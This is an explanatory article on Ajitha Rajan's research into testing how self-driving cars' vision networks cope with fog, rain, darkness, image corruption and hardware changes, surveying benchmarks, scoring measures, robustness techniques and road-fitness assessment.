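# Ajitha Rajan's studies of how vision networks for self-driving cars cope with weather, light and image corruption

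## Ajitha Rajan's research on vision systems for self-driving cars

Ajitha Rajan is Professor of Software Testing and Verification at the University of Edinburgh. Her research has two main branches, automated software testing and artificial intelligence for medicine, and her work on self-driving cars belongs to the first. The software that recognises what a self-driving car's cameras record consists largely of deep neural networks, programs that learn from example images instead of following a programmer's rules. With students and industrial partners, Rajan studies how to test these networks and how well they work when there are changes in the weather, the light, the image quality or the computer that runs them.

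### What a perception network does in a vehicle

A perception network is a deep neural network that identifies objects, lanes or other regions in a vehicle's camera images. In object detection, a common version of the task, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Other software discards low-confidence boxes, tracks the rest from frame to frame, and uses them to plan steering and braking. Many vehicles also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and combine those readings with the camera's.

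An error early in this chain affects everything after it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the consequences. The car may brake for an obstacle that is not there, or fail to brake for a real one that the network missed. A box in the wrong place leads to a misjudged distance, and classing a pedestrian as a stationary object can lead to a manoeuvre that endangers them.

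Late detection can do as much damage as no detection. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, the second the braking itself. At 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and about 51 on wet. So a wet road can double the distance at which the network must recognise a stop sign, and the rain that wets the road also spoils the picture.

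### Why good scores in clear weather mislead

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs match the labels people gave the training images. The network learns to rely on whichever edges, colours and textures predicted the labels in those images. Fog reduces contrast, and a low sun overexposes part of the frame and leaves the rest in shadow. If the training set contains few such images, training does little to stop the network from relying on patterns that fog and glare destroy.

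Developers commonly test a vision network on images set aside from their own collection. If the collection shows mostly fine days, so does the test, and it does not expose the network's weakness in bad weather. In *Vision Checklist*, a paper Rajan co-wrote that presents a framework for testing image models, Du, Legastelois and colleagues (2022) warn that held-out images may not represent the conditions in which a model is deployed.

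A study by another group shows how large the gap can be. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They tested the detectors, without further training, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from a second collection, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and the area its box shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

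Night lowered the detectors' average scores by 50 to 63 per cent from their clear-weather level. Rain lowered them by 19 to 35 per cent, snow by 16 to 24, and fog by at most 3. The drop at night varied widely between kinds of object. It was 22 to 34 per cent for cars, 35 to 49 for people and 73 to 91 for trucks. The truck figures are uncertain because the night images contained only 22 trucks, yet the overall average gives trucks the same weight as the 2,000 cars.

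Missing training data may explain only part of the loss. A night image holds less information than a daytime one, and training cannot restore what the sensor did not record. The two collections may also differ in cameras and streets, but the loss in fog, also measured on the second collection, was tiny, which suggests that changing collections did little harm by itself.

The fog result also seems to conflict with the findings of Vassilev and colleagues, who report that dim light, from fog or a low sun, hurt perception most, but the two groups tested different things. Vassilev and colleagues worked mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured how confidently five networks recognised a single stop sign as the car approached. The networks had learned from general photographs, not driving scenes, and the researchers found that the effect grew with distance. "Fog" can mean a light haze over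 nearby traffic or a bank that hides a sign 50 metres away, so a result for fog is hard to interpret without knowing how dense the fog was and how far away the object stood.

The obvious remedy is to train networks on more varied images. Vassilev and colleagues call training on data for every possible road condition the only known approach, but add that such data is costly to collect and label and that complete coverage is inherently hard to reach. Testing is still needed to find out which conditions a given network can handle.

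### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation is a change in an image that arises without an attacker, such as fog, rain, glare, darkness, blur or sensor noise. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone designs to make the network fail.

The best-known example from driving is a stop sign with stickers on it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) presents an algorithm that searches for a pattern that fools a network across a wide range of camera distances and angles. The attacker prints the pattern and sticks it to the sign. The researchers made the pattern look like graffiti so that passers-by would not find it suspicious.

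Definitions of adversarial perturbations vary. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe perturbations that human eyes cannot perceive, which would exclude the stickers. Vassilev and colleagues count even bad weather, vandalism and objects that happen to block the view among "adversarial" driving scenarios. Intent distinguishes adversarial from natural perturbations more clearly. By that criterion, ordinary graffiti on a sign is natural, even if it looks much like the stickers, because whoever sprayed it was not trying to mislead a neural network.

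Safety and security problems call for different work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs and deployment conditions, in surroundings that contain no adversary. Fog fits that description. An engineer can estimate from weather records how often fog will occur on a route and how dense it will be, then test the network at those densities. Those estimates lose their value when there is an attacker, who can look for the one rare input on which the network fails, and for another after the developers have repaired the first. A security engineer therefore has to consider the worst case and who could get at the sign, the camera or the software. Fog is still only mainly a safety problem, and the sticker only mainly a security one, because the injury to a pedestrian may be the same in both cases.

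Rajan has helped to set out these terms for a wider scientific audience. With the mathematician Desmond Higham, a colleague, she edited "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems", a theme issue of the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions A* that appeared in July 2026. Autonomous driving is among its applications, alongside weather forecasting, chest X-rays and age verification. In a blog post about the issue, Higham gives its three central definitions:

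- **Safety:** an AI system should fulfil its functional requirements, so that it operates reliably.
- **Security:** it must withstand malicious or inadvertent perturbations and protect against vulnerabilities.
- **Robustness:** it should adapt well when its training data or the surroundings in which it is used change, whether naturally or unexpectedly.

Under these definitions, bad weather is primarily a robustness problem. It becomes a safety problem when the network cannot cope with fog and misses a pedestrian that the car is required to detect. The boundaries are not sharp, since the word "inadvertent" extends security to unintended disturbances, and Higham calls the three topics interconnected. In experiments, robustness usually has a narrower, measurable meaning, which is how well a network maintains its performance when its input or operating conditions change.

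Higham illustrates the adversarial case with a handwritten line about robots, in which a state-of-the-art AI system read "may not injure" as "may now injure" after a change to the pixels that a human reader does not notice. Higham adds that AI systems also make mistakes without outside intervention, and closes by quoting Tamara Kolda's opinion piece in the issue: "We can never have all the data". Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty for driving in bad weather.

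### From program code to neural networks

Rajan worked on testing conventional software before she turned to neural networks. She studied information technology at the University of Madras and took her doctorate under Mats Heimdahl at the University of Minnesota, in 2008 according to one university profile and 2009 according to another. She then held postdoctoral posts in Oxford and Grenoble before becoming a lecturer at Edinburgh in December 2012 and a professor in 2024. An older University of Edinburgh profile lists her research interests as formal methods (using mathematics to specify and check what a program does), generating test cases automatically, and coverage metrics for code, design and requirements.

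A coverage metric measures how much of something a set of tests has exercised, such as the share of a program's statements that ran at least once or the share of its requirements that at least one test checked. A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an output is correct, such as a formula, an earlier version of the program or a person. A pass rate of 99 per cent means little unless the reader knows both the coverage and the oracle, because the tests may have skipped half of the program or the oracle may have accepted wrong answers.

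Code coverage does not work well for testing perception networks. A typical network performs the same sequence of arithmetic for every image, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, so one photograph can exercise almost all of its code without testing how the network handles fog. Requirements coverage works better, provided that somebody writes the requirements down. If a car must detect a pedestrian at 40 metres by day, at dusk, and in fog of a stated density, the tester can assemble images for each of those conditions and their combinations, and can see which ones are missing. A test set gathered by driving around covers only the weather encountered on those drives.

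An oracle, meaning a way to check whether the network's output is correct, is harder to supply. According to *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by another group, the main difficulty with image classification is that it has no formal specification in the usual sense. Ideally the network should match human perception, but nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Expectation management in AI* notes that solving this oracle problem typically requires extensive human involvement. For images, the standard solution is human labels. A tester can save labour by adding artificial fog to a labelled image and assuming that the label still holds. That assumption is sound only while a person could still see the object, so the tester has to state it openly, as *Vision Checklist* calls for in each of its tests.

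An explicit criterion for passing can also be based on the vehicle's task. Vassilev and colleagues average the confidences of five networks and require the result to reach a threshold while the car is still farther from the stop sign than its stopping distance. This is a better criterion than a score averaged over thousands of images because it tests whether the car could have stopped. The threshold is still a judgement, which Vassilev and colleagues made for this one scenario and do not offer as a universal benchmark.

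### Driving projects and partners

The doctoral projects listed on Rajan's University of Edinburgh page suggest how she came to study self-driving cars. Vanya Yaneva used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, to run software tests faster. Chao Peng worked on test generation and coverage for GPU programs. Nick Louloudakis tested deep learning frameworks, the software libraries engineers use to build and run neural networks. The perception networks in self-driving cars depend on the same chips and libraries.

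AutoTest, her main project on driving, continued in this direction. It was a Royal Society Industry Fellowship, which pays for an academic to work with a company. Her partner was Codeplay, an Edinburgh firm that makes software for running programs on different kinds of processor. The University of Edinburgh's *Ajitha Rajan awarded Royal Society Industrial Fellowship* (2021) announced two years of funding from March 2022, while Rajan's page dates the project 2022–2025. The plan was to develop her group's automated testing tool further and build it into a Codeplay product that would help assess the safety of perception tasks, namely the detection of vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, traffic lights and obstacles.

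Codeplay explained the partnership in *Studentship*, a 2023 advertisement for a doctoral student whom Rajan and Codeplay's Mehdi Goli would supervise. According to the advertisement, much of the existing work on testing vehicle perception had concentrated on images, by generating scenes of bad weather or adversarial pictures, and had overlooked the safety violations that can arise when a network interacts with its hardware accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that makes it fast enough for driving.

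The advertisement lists three problems. The first is faults in the acceleration, which can make a sound network's output wrong. The second is timing, because a correct answer may come too late. At 30 miles per hour, one more second of delay adds about 13 metres to the stopping distance. The third is error handling, meaning what the system does once something has gone wrong. These were aims for a doctorate, not yet findings, but they extend the idea of robustness to changes in the computational environment, meaning the software framework, compiler and hardware on which a trained network runs. Rajan's group has also studied that environment for image-recognition models, using a tool called DeltaNN.

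In principle, the two problems can add up. Fog may lower the confidence score for a pedestrian to just above the car's cutoff for keeping a detection. A small numerical difference between two chips, harmless on a clear day, could then determine whether the software keeps the detection.

RobustCheck, a joint project with the Chinese technology company Huawei from 2024 to 2026, concerns the robustness of compiler optimisations and deep learning frameworks, according to its full title. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges them to save time, and an error in that step can alter what a network computes. The project has no connection with weather, and is relevant to driving only to the extent that vehicles run networks that have passed through such tools.

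Rajan supervises Yulin Jin's doctoral research on scenario-based testing for autonomous driving. A scenario describes a situation that unfolds over time, including the road, the other road users and their movements, the weather and the light. The tester runs the driving system through it, usually in a simulator, and judges what the car does. The approach to a stop sign that Vassilev and colleagues used is a very simple scenario. Such tests can catch failures that tests on single images would miss, such as when a network recognises a pedestrian in most frames but fails to detect them during the second in which the car should brake. They can also show that an error in one frame did no harm.

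Self-driving cars are one of Rajan's several research interests. Of the five funded projects on her page, three are biomedical, and AutoTest is the only one about vehicles. On her Edinburgh Robotics profile page, she describes her interest as testing and verifying "behaviour in self driving cars and other autonomous systems", together with explainable AI for medical imaging. According to the University of Edinburgh's profile *Ajitha Rajan*, her work on medical diagnostics, cars and compilers shares the aim of bridging the gap between functional correctness and performance. In a car, the network has to recognise a pedestrian correctly, using the vehicle's own hardware, in time for the car to stop.

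## How to test a vision model under changed weather, light and image quality

To test a perception network's robustness, an engineer chooses perturbations that match the conditions the car will drive in and sets their strength. The engineer then checks that the original label still fits each altered image, runs the network, and reports the results separately for each condition. A mistake at any of these steps can make a weak network look robust.

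### Vision Checklist

*Vision Checklist*, the 2022 framework that Rajan co-wrote, turned this procedure into software. Du and colleagues designed it for image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture a single label. It divides a picture into patches and applies one of four operations:

- **Rotation** turns some of the patches.
- **Occlusion** replaces patches with blank background.
- **Blur** reduces the picture to fewer pixels and rebuilds it from them.
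- **Shuffling** puts the patches in a different order.

The tester can alter patches at random, or only those in the centre or around the edge. They can also swap the background, add an adversarial perturbation, or fill in the regions that mattered most to the network's answer.

Each test starts from a written hypothesis. In one template, the hypothesis is roughly that after a random p per cent of the patches are rotated, the network gives q per cent of the pictures the same label as before. If the tester sets p at 50 and q at 90, a network that keeps its label on 84 pictures out of 100 fails. The assumption that the original label still holds is reasonable for a cougar with a few rotated patches, but doubtful after a shuffle that breaks up the animal's shape.

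Du and colleagues compared the pass rates of two networks, the vision transformer ViT, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and ResNet50, an older convolutional design. Occlusion did far more harm than rotation or blur, and changes to the centre of the picture did more harm than changes to the edge. ViT withstood the patch operations better than ResNet50. It also did better on standard collections of unusual and corrupted images, including ImageNet-C, whose corruptions cover the whole picture, which suggests that its advantage was not just a result of using patches in the test. On photographs of birds with swapped backgrounds, average accuracy was high, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was fairly low because the network relied heavily on the background.

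The software gives the system designer a report that lists the pass rate for each operation and type of test, with the hypothesis behind each. It can also include heat maps of the image regions that influenced an answer. Du and colleagues meant the report to fill the evaluation section of a model card, a document that describes a model's performance and intended use, and hoped that regulators would read it too.

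The tests used no driving scenes. Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of everyday things, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. In general collections the subject usually sits in the middle of the frame, whereas a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may be a few dozen pixels near the edge, so the finding that the centre matters most cannot be applied to driving. The tests also did not measure whether a network puts a box in the right place, or how its performance changes with distance. Occlusion resembles dirt on a lens and blur resembles poor focus, but shuffled patches have no equivalent on the road.

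*Vision Checklist* is now mainly of historical interest as a test for vehicles, though its requirement to state a hypothesis is still sound. Newer driving tests add weather effects of graded severity to road scenes, run whole driving systems in simulators, and search for the conditions at which a network begins to fail.

### Choosing perturbations and setting their strength

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) reviewed the literature and found 38 kinds of perturbation, from sensor noise and blur to snow, fog and false colours. The study discarded those that could spoil the scene itself, which left 32. For example, a large enough rotation turns the road upside down, and testers can't judge a network's driving from its failure on such a picture.

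The researchers increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This let them set the severity levels and check that the labels still applied at the same time, but only by eye and for the scene as a whole. For object detection, testers need to check each object, because a person can still understand a foggy street in which a pedestrian 80 metres away has vanished.

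Fog can also be set in physical units. In the usual model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera without being scattered is

e^(−βd)

where d is the distance in metres and β measures the density of the fog. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with artificial fog, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. For an object 50 metres away, the share is 78, 61 and 37 per cent. The strongest fog in a November 2026 study, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, has a β of 0.06, which leaves 5 per cent. "Maximum fog" in one test can thus be three times as dense as in another, and only the units reveal it.

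How much the pixels change is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms a vision model. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found that fog and added brightness alter pixels across the whole image but leave its local structure intact. Impulse noise, a scatter of bright and dark dots, changes only a few pixels but does drastic harm.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their perturbations on two driver-assistance systems. SegFormer assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, and DAVE-2 sets the steering and throttle directly from the camera image. SegFormer's score, which measures how well its regions overlap the true ones, was 0.66 on unaltered images. It averaged 0.41 under impulse noise, 0.56 in fog (with a low of 0.29) and 0.64 in snow. For DAVE-2, snow was among the worst perturbations in one simulator, where the system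 completed only 30 per cent of its drives, but in another simulator it completed 96 per cent. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to how the two simulators model a car's motion, so a test of one network in one simulator is weak evidence about the effects of snow in general.

### Scoring the results

Michaelis and colleagues defined three measures that separate how good a detector is from how well it copes with change:

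- **Clean performance** is the score on unaltered test images.
- **Mean performance under corruption** is the average score on altered images, taken first over the severity levels of each corruption and then over all the corruptions.
- **Relative performance under corruption** is that mean divided by the clean performance.

The benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five levels each, and developers must not train on any of them. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 36.4 on clean street scenes from Cityscapes and averaged 12.2 on corrupted ones, keeping 33 per cent of its performance. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same design kept 50 per cent. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which is another reason not to judge a car's network on everyday photographs.

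An invented example shows how the measures work. Two detectors face five levels of fog:

| Detector | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean in fog | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 32 | 27 | 20 | 12 | 25.4 | 63.5% |
| B | 36 | 34 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 20 | 28.0 | 77.8% |

Detector A is better than detector B on clean images but worse on average in fog. A still leads in the lightest fog, the two tie at level 2, and B leads from level 3. A would be the better choice on a route that never sees more than a light mist.

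Li and colleagues found that the detector with the best score on clean images can fail in conditions where others pass. They scored three detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms, and required at least 0.65. YOLO11s scored highest on clean images, at 0.782, but in medium fog combined with the strongest darkness it failed with 0.643, while the other two passed with 0.663 and 0.667. Such reversals were the exception. YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007 of the 4,201 combinations of weather and light they tried, compared with 2,266 and 489 for the other two.

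A detector that keeps more of its clear-weather score than another can still perform worse in bad weather. In the tests on real weather by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN kept 80 per cent of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75 per cent, but YOLO11m still had the higher average in bad weather, 0.51 against 0.45. Averages can also obscure dangerous weaknesses in particular conditions. Faster R-CNN's 80 per cent counted as "moderately robust" on the study's own scale, although the detector lost half of its score at night and 80 per cent of its score for buses at night. The night images contained only 57 buses, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a loss that large should be reported prominently. A useful report gives a score for each condition and each kind of object, along with the number of objects used to calculate it.

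### Searching for the point of failure

Fixed severity levels leave gaps between them. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the strength of an artificial condition in steps of 2.5 per cent until the detector's output no longer matched its output on the original image. They did this for 100 images and seven conditions, including fog, rain, snow and darkness, and averaged the strengths at which each detector first failed. Faster R-CNN first failed at an average of 71.9 per cent of full strength, and the other three detectors at averages between 39.6 and 43.5 per cent.

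Faster R-CNN failed at an average fog strength of 70 per cent, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on it in thicker fog would be dangerous. It may also be dangerous in much thinner fog, because a detector that fails at 50 per cent on one image and 90 per cent on another still averages 70. The standard deviation in fog for another detector, Detectron2, was 25 percentage points. Pettersen and Zhu therefore suggest that a threshold may have to take the spread into account.

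Two other features make the test lenient. It compares the detector's output with its earlier output on the clear image, so mistakes already present there do not count. It also checks only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector can stop detecting a pedestrian and still pass because it recognises the car alongside.

Conditions can also occur together, and separate limits for fog and darkness do not show what happens on a foggy night. Nine strengths each of fog, low light and rain make 729 combinations. To avoid testing them all, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested combinations from nearby results and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. Their program then tests the combination predicted to settle the most doubtful pass-or-fail decisions, updates the estimates, and repeats.

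The program stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it wrongly passed no more than 5 per cent of the failing combinations and wrongly failed no more than 5 per cent of the passing ones. In the other two runs, only six or thirteen combinations failed, and the program missed one of them. Any sampling method is most likely to overlook failures when they are rare. The map is specific to one detector. When the researchers used one detector's map to predict another's results, the share of wrong decisions rose from about 1 per cent to 34.5 per cent.

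### Synthetic and real weather

Testers use artificial weather because they cannot produce real fog of a chosen density on the same street with the same traffic. The scores may not carry over to real weather. In experiments by Pettersen and Zhu, the confidence scores of all the detectors fell sharply as soon as snow reached 2.5 per cent strength, then recovered gradually as the snow grew heavier. The researchers attribute this to the image software and say that its scales need calibrating against real visibility and rainfall.

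Their result for darkness is harder to accept. Pettersen and Zhu concluded that the detectors can operate effectively at night because they held up until the images were almost black. But Mahin and colleagues measured heavy losses in performance on real night images. The two studies used different networks and measures, but darkening a daytime photograph also leaves out much of what makes night difficult, such as headlamp glare and sensor noise in low light.

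Researchers have studied fog more closely. For *SynFog* (2024), they filled an indoor chamber with mist, measured its density with a laser and photographed objects through it. As the mist thickened, images from a fuller simulation of the light and the camera followed the trend of the real photographs, but images from the standard fog model did not. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), there is still no widely accepted measure of how realistic fog in driving images is. People in that study chose which of two artificial fogs looked better, but their choices do not show how a network will respond.

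Some evidence supports using artificial corruptions in place of real bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of an image, using both artificially corrupted street scenes and real bad-weather images from the ACDC collection. Average performance on the two sets correlated strongly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports positive correlations for individual corruptions, and concludes that photographing the real conditions is unnecessary.

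A strong correlation between scores in artificial and real weather means that networks which do well in one tend to do well in the other, so artificial images are a cheap way to rank candidates. The correlation does not show how much worse a given network will do in real weather. If every network scored 20 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would still be perfect. An engineer who needs to know whether a car can detect pedestrians in fog has to confirm the result on real images.

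Real bad-weather images also need checking. Michaelis and colleagues found that a detector lost less than 1 per cent of its score on "rainy" images from BDD100K, many of which showed only wet roads. At the other extreme, *DinoRADE* (2026) estimated that weather completely blocked the camera's view in 4,900 of the 35,000 frames in K-Radar, a driving dataset that also includes radar. A camera network cannot succeed on such frames, so including them in its average score mixes the camera's limits with the network's.

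### Labels that miss objects

Real bad weather also hides objects from the people who label the images. In *CADENet*, Khairy and Elias (2026) tested software that cleans up an image before detection. They used 1,327 images from DAWN, a bad-weather collection whose annotators had worked from the degraded pictures. After cleaning, the detector found 101 more of the labelled objects but also produced 199 more apparent false alarms. Some of these were real objects that the annotators could not see. In one hazy image, the detector found half of the labelled objects before cleaning and all of them afterwards, but it also found an unlabelled vehicle, which was scored as a false alarm.

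Only relabelling by hand could show how many of the 199 were real errors. Khairy and Elias therefore prefer recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, because missing labels do not lower it. But recall does not count false alarms, and a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is also dangerous. Recall also covers only objects that the annotators could see, which are likely to be easier to detect.

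Labels for clear-weather images also miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that relabelling standard collections, including KITTI and Cityscapes, increased the number of labelled objects in every one. If fog is added to a clear image after labelling, it can completely hide a car that is still in the labels, and the network is then penalised for missing it. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with views of the same places in normal conditions. These views can help an annotator identify a sign or a building in fog, but not a car that was there on only one of the two visits.

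## Which techniques make perception networks more robust

None of Rajan's papers listed in the dblp bibliography up to February 2026 compares techniques for making driving networks more robust, so the evidence in this section comes from other groups. Her most closely related work addresses other problems. FetaFix, a 2025 tool from her group, finds and repairs faults that arise when engineers convert a trained network from one framework to another. Her 2026 paper with Yulin Jin at SEAMS, a software engineering conference, is about how well test scenarios cover sequences of manoeuvres.

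### Training on altered images

In data augmentation, the developer adds fog, blur or noise to a labelled image, keeps the label, and trains the network on both versions. This makes the network more likely to rely on features that remain recognisable after the alteration. Some variants erase random patches or blend two images. Training takes longer, but the finished network runs at the same speed.

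The results are mostly favourable. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that augmentation and continual learning, in which a network keeps training as new data arrive, improved performance in unfamiliar environments. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), further training on perturbed data helped with rain, glare and sensor faults without harming performance in normal conditions.

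Pettersen and Zhu found that augmenting training images with artificial bad weather brought diminishing returns, and that too much of it made detectors forget what they had learned before. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2023) searches for the best strength of augmentation for four detectors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that synthetic training data can worsen performance on real roads. One possible reason is that the network learns the quirks of the artificial fog. If so, a test that uses the same fog software would show an improvement that does not carry over to real roads.

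Domain adaptation reduces the reliance on artificial weather by training the network on images from the target conditions, often without labels. Someone still has to collect those images, and the network may remain weak in conditions they do not show.

Style transfer repaints a photograph with the textures of another picture, often a painting, but keeps the outlines, so the network has to rely more on shape. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues found that adding such images to the training set made detectors substantially more robust to corruptions they had never trained on. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applied the idea to networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

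That study reports relative performance under corruption, which can mislead when training changes the clean score. If a network's clean score falls from 40 to 36 while its score in fog stays at 20, its relative performance rises from 50 to 56 per cent, although the network is no better in fog and worse on a clear day. Developers should compare both scores before and after training.

### Adversarial training

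Adversarial training replaces randomly chosen alterations with the most harmful ones the developer can find. Its usual objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network, θ its weights, and L the loss, which grows as the output gets further from the label. The inner step searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If the search takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

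The limit ε is normally small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. Dense fog alters an image far more, and resistance to tiny worst-case changes does not guarantee resistance to fog. For a developer mainly concerned with weather, adversarial training is a computationally demanding first step.

### Correction while the car is driving

Software can also clean each image before the network receives it, for example by averaging neighbouring pixels to reduce noise. This can work with a network that is already trained, but it adds delay and can remove useful detail. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) notes that randomly resizing or padding images weakens adversarial attacks but may also lower accuracy. In Khairy and Elias's tests on real bad weather, cleaning helped the detector find more labelled objects but also increased apparent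 false alarms.

Another technique combines the network's answers from several frames. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* took a vote over five to seven frames, which raised mean average precision by 2.7 per cent. The paper attributes the gain to overlapping votes, 90 of them during a three-second disturbance, but neighbouring votes share most of their frames, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent checks. At 30 votes a second, seven frames span less than a quarter of a second, while the disturbances lasted two to five seconds, so voting can correct an error that flickers from frame to frame but not one that persists throughout the glare.

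### Do the gains carry over to new conditions?

*RESBev* (2026) compares two add-ons, RESBev and BEVDiffuser, for networks that turn sensor data into a map of the surroundings seen from above. One of the networks, BEVFormer, uses only cameras, and the other, BEVFusion, also uses lidar. The study separates "seen" corruptions, which include fog and brightness, from "unseen" ones, which include snow and darkness. Higher scores are better:

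| System | Clean | Seen corruptions | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer alone | 51.8 | 33.8 | 27.9 |
| BEVFormer with BEVDiffuser | 53.7 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 53.3 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| BEVFusion alone | 70.9 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| BEVFusion with BEVDiffuser | 71.9 | 66.9 | 63.9 |
| BEVFusion with RESBev | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.9 |

Both add-ons slightly raised scores on clean data, so improving robustness does not always reduce performance in good conditions. However, *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks* lists lower accuracy on clean data among the drawbacks of earlier methods, along with longer training or running times.

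The gains also held on the unseen corruptions, where BEVFormer kept 95 per cent of its clean score with RESBev and 54 per cent without it. However, the unseen corruptions were fairly similar to the seen ones, because both sets include weather, changes in light and adversarial attacks.

Some scores are surprisingly high. BEVFusion with RESBev scored 72.0 in fog, slightly more than on clean images, and BEVFormer with RESBev lost only about two points when a camera failed. The systems may be using information that the corruption left intact, such as other cameras, earlier frames or, in BEVFusion, lidar. Real fog can degrade all of these at once, so the gains need to be confirmed there.

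## Deciding whether a perception network is fit for the road

Once developers have strengthened a network, an assessor must decide whether a car may rely on it, and in which conditions. The assessor describes the conditions in which the car will drive, sets a minimum score for each, tests the network in the form that will run in the car, tests the whole driving system, and defines what the vehicle does outside those conditions. Rajan's work with Nikolaos Louloudakis and others concerns the form of the network that runs in the car, and the evidence on the other steps comes from other groups.

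### Describing where and when the car may drive

An operational design domain is the set of road, weather, light and speed conditions in which a driving system should work. An assessor can test an entry such as "up to 50 km/h by day, in fog with a β of up to 0.01", but "light fog" is too vague to test.

Simulation can help to find a network's limits. Vassilev and colleagues ran their stop-sign test in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then in 1,056 more that included harsher weather. To pass, the five networks had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car, travelling at 30 miles per hour, came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. They passed in many combinations. Confidence fell as fog thickened, whether or not something blocked the view, and results were least consistent in dense fog with the sun ten degrees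 below the horizon, a night-time position that the study counts as "low sun".

Obstruction could cause a failure even in clear weather, as the first of these three simulated drives shows:

| Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 for good | Highest speed from which the car could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m | 31 km/h (dry road) |
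| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.55 m | 21 km/h (wet road) |
| Heavy rain, fog and dim light, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m | 15 km/h (wet road) |

The speeds come from the study's stopping-distance formula, using a reaction time of one second. In the drive with the tree, confidence briefly rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell sharply. Vassilev and colleagues count such a drop as a failure because the car might stop braking.

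The test used the dry-road stopping distance even in rain, although a wet road roughly doubles that distance. Some of the rainy drives that passed might therefore fail if the test used the wet-road distance.

An operator can keep a car off the road in dense fog but cannot keep parked ambulances off its route. Where the network might miss a sign at a junction, the car must either approach slowly enough to stop or get the sign's information from another source. A stored map can supply a permanent sign, but not one that roadworkers put up that morning.

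### Setting the pass marks

A minimum score should depend on the harm an error could cause. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply a method from ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car will be in the situation, and whether the driver could still prevent the accident. The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. For example, missing an object in unfamiliar conditions can kill someone, so the safety goal is for the network to detect and classify objects reliably in varied and unfamiliar scenes.

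That goal does not contain a number, so the engineer still has to decide what "reliably" means. Vassilev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75, partly to limit false alarms and partly because other researchers commonly use thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. It is therefore a reasonable convention, but the engineer cannot tell from it how many stop signs the car would miss.

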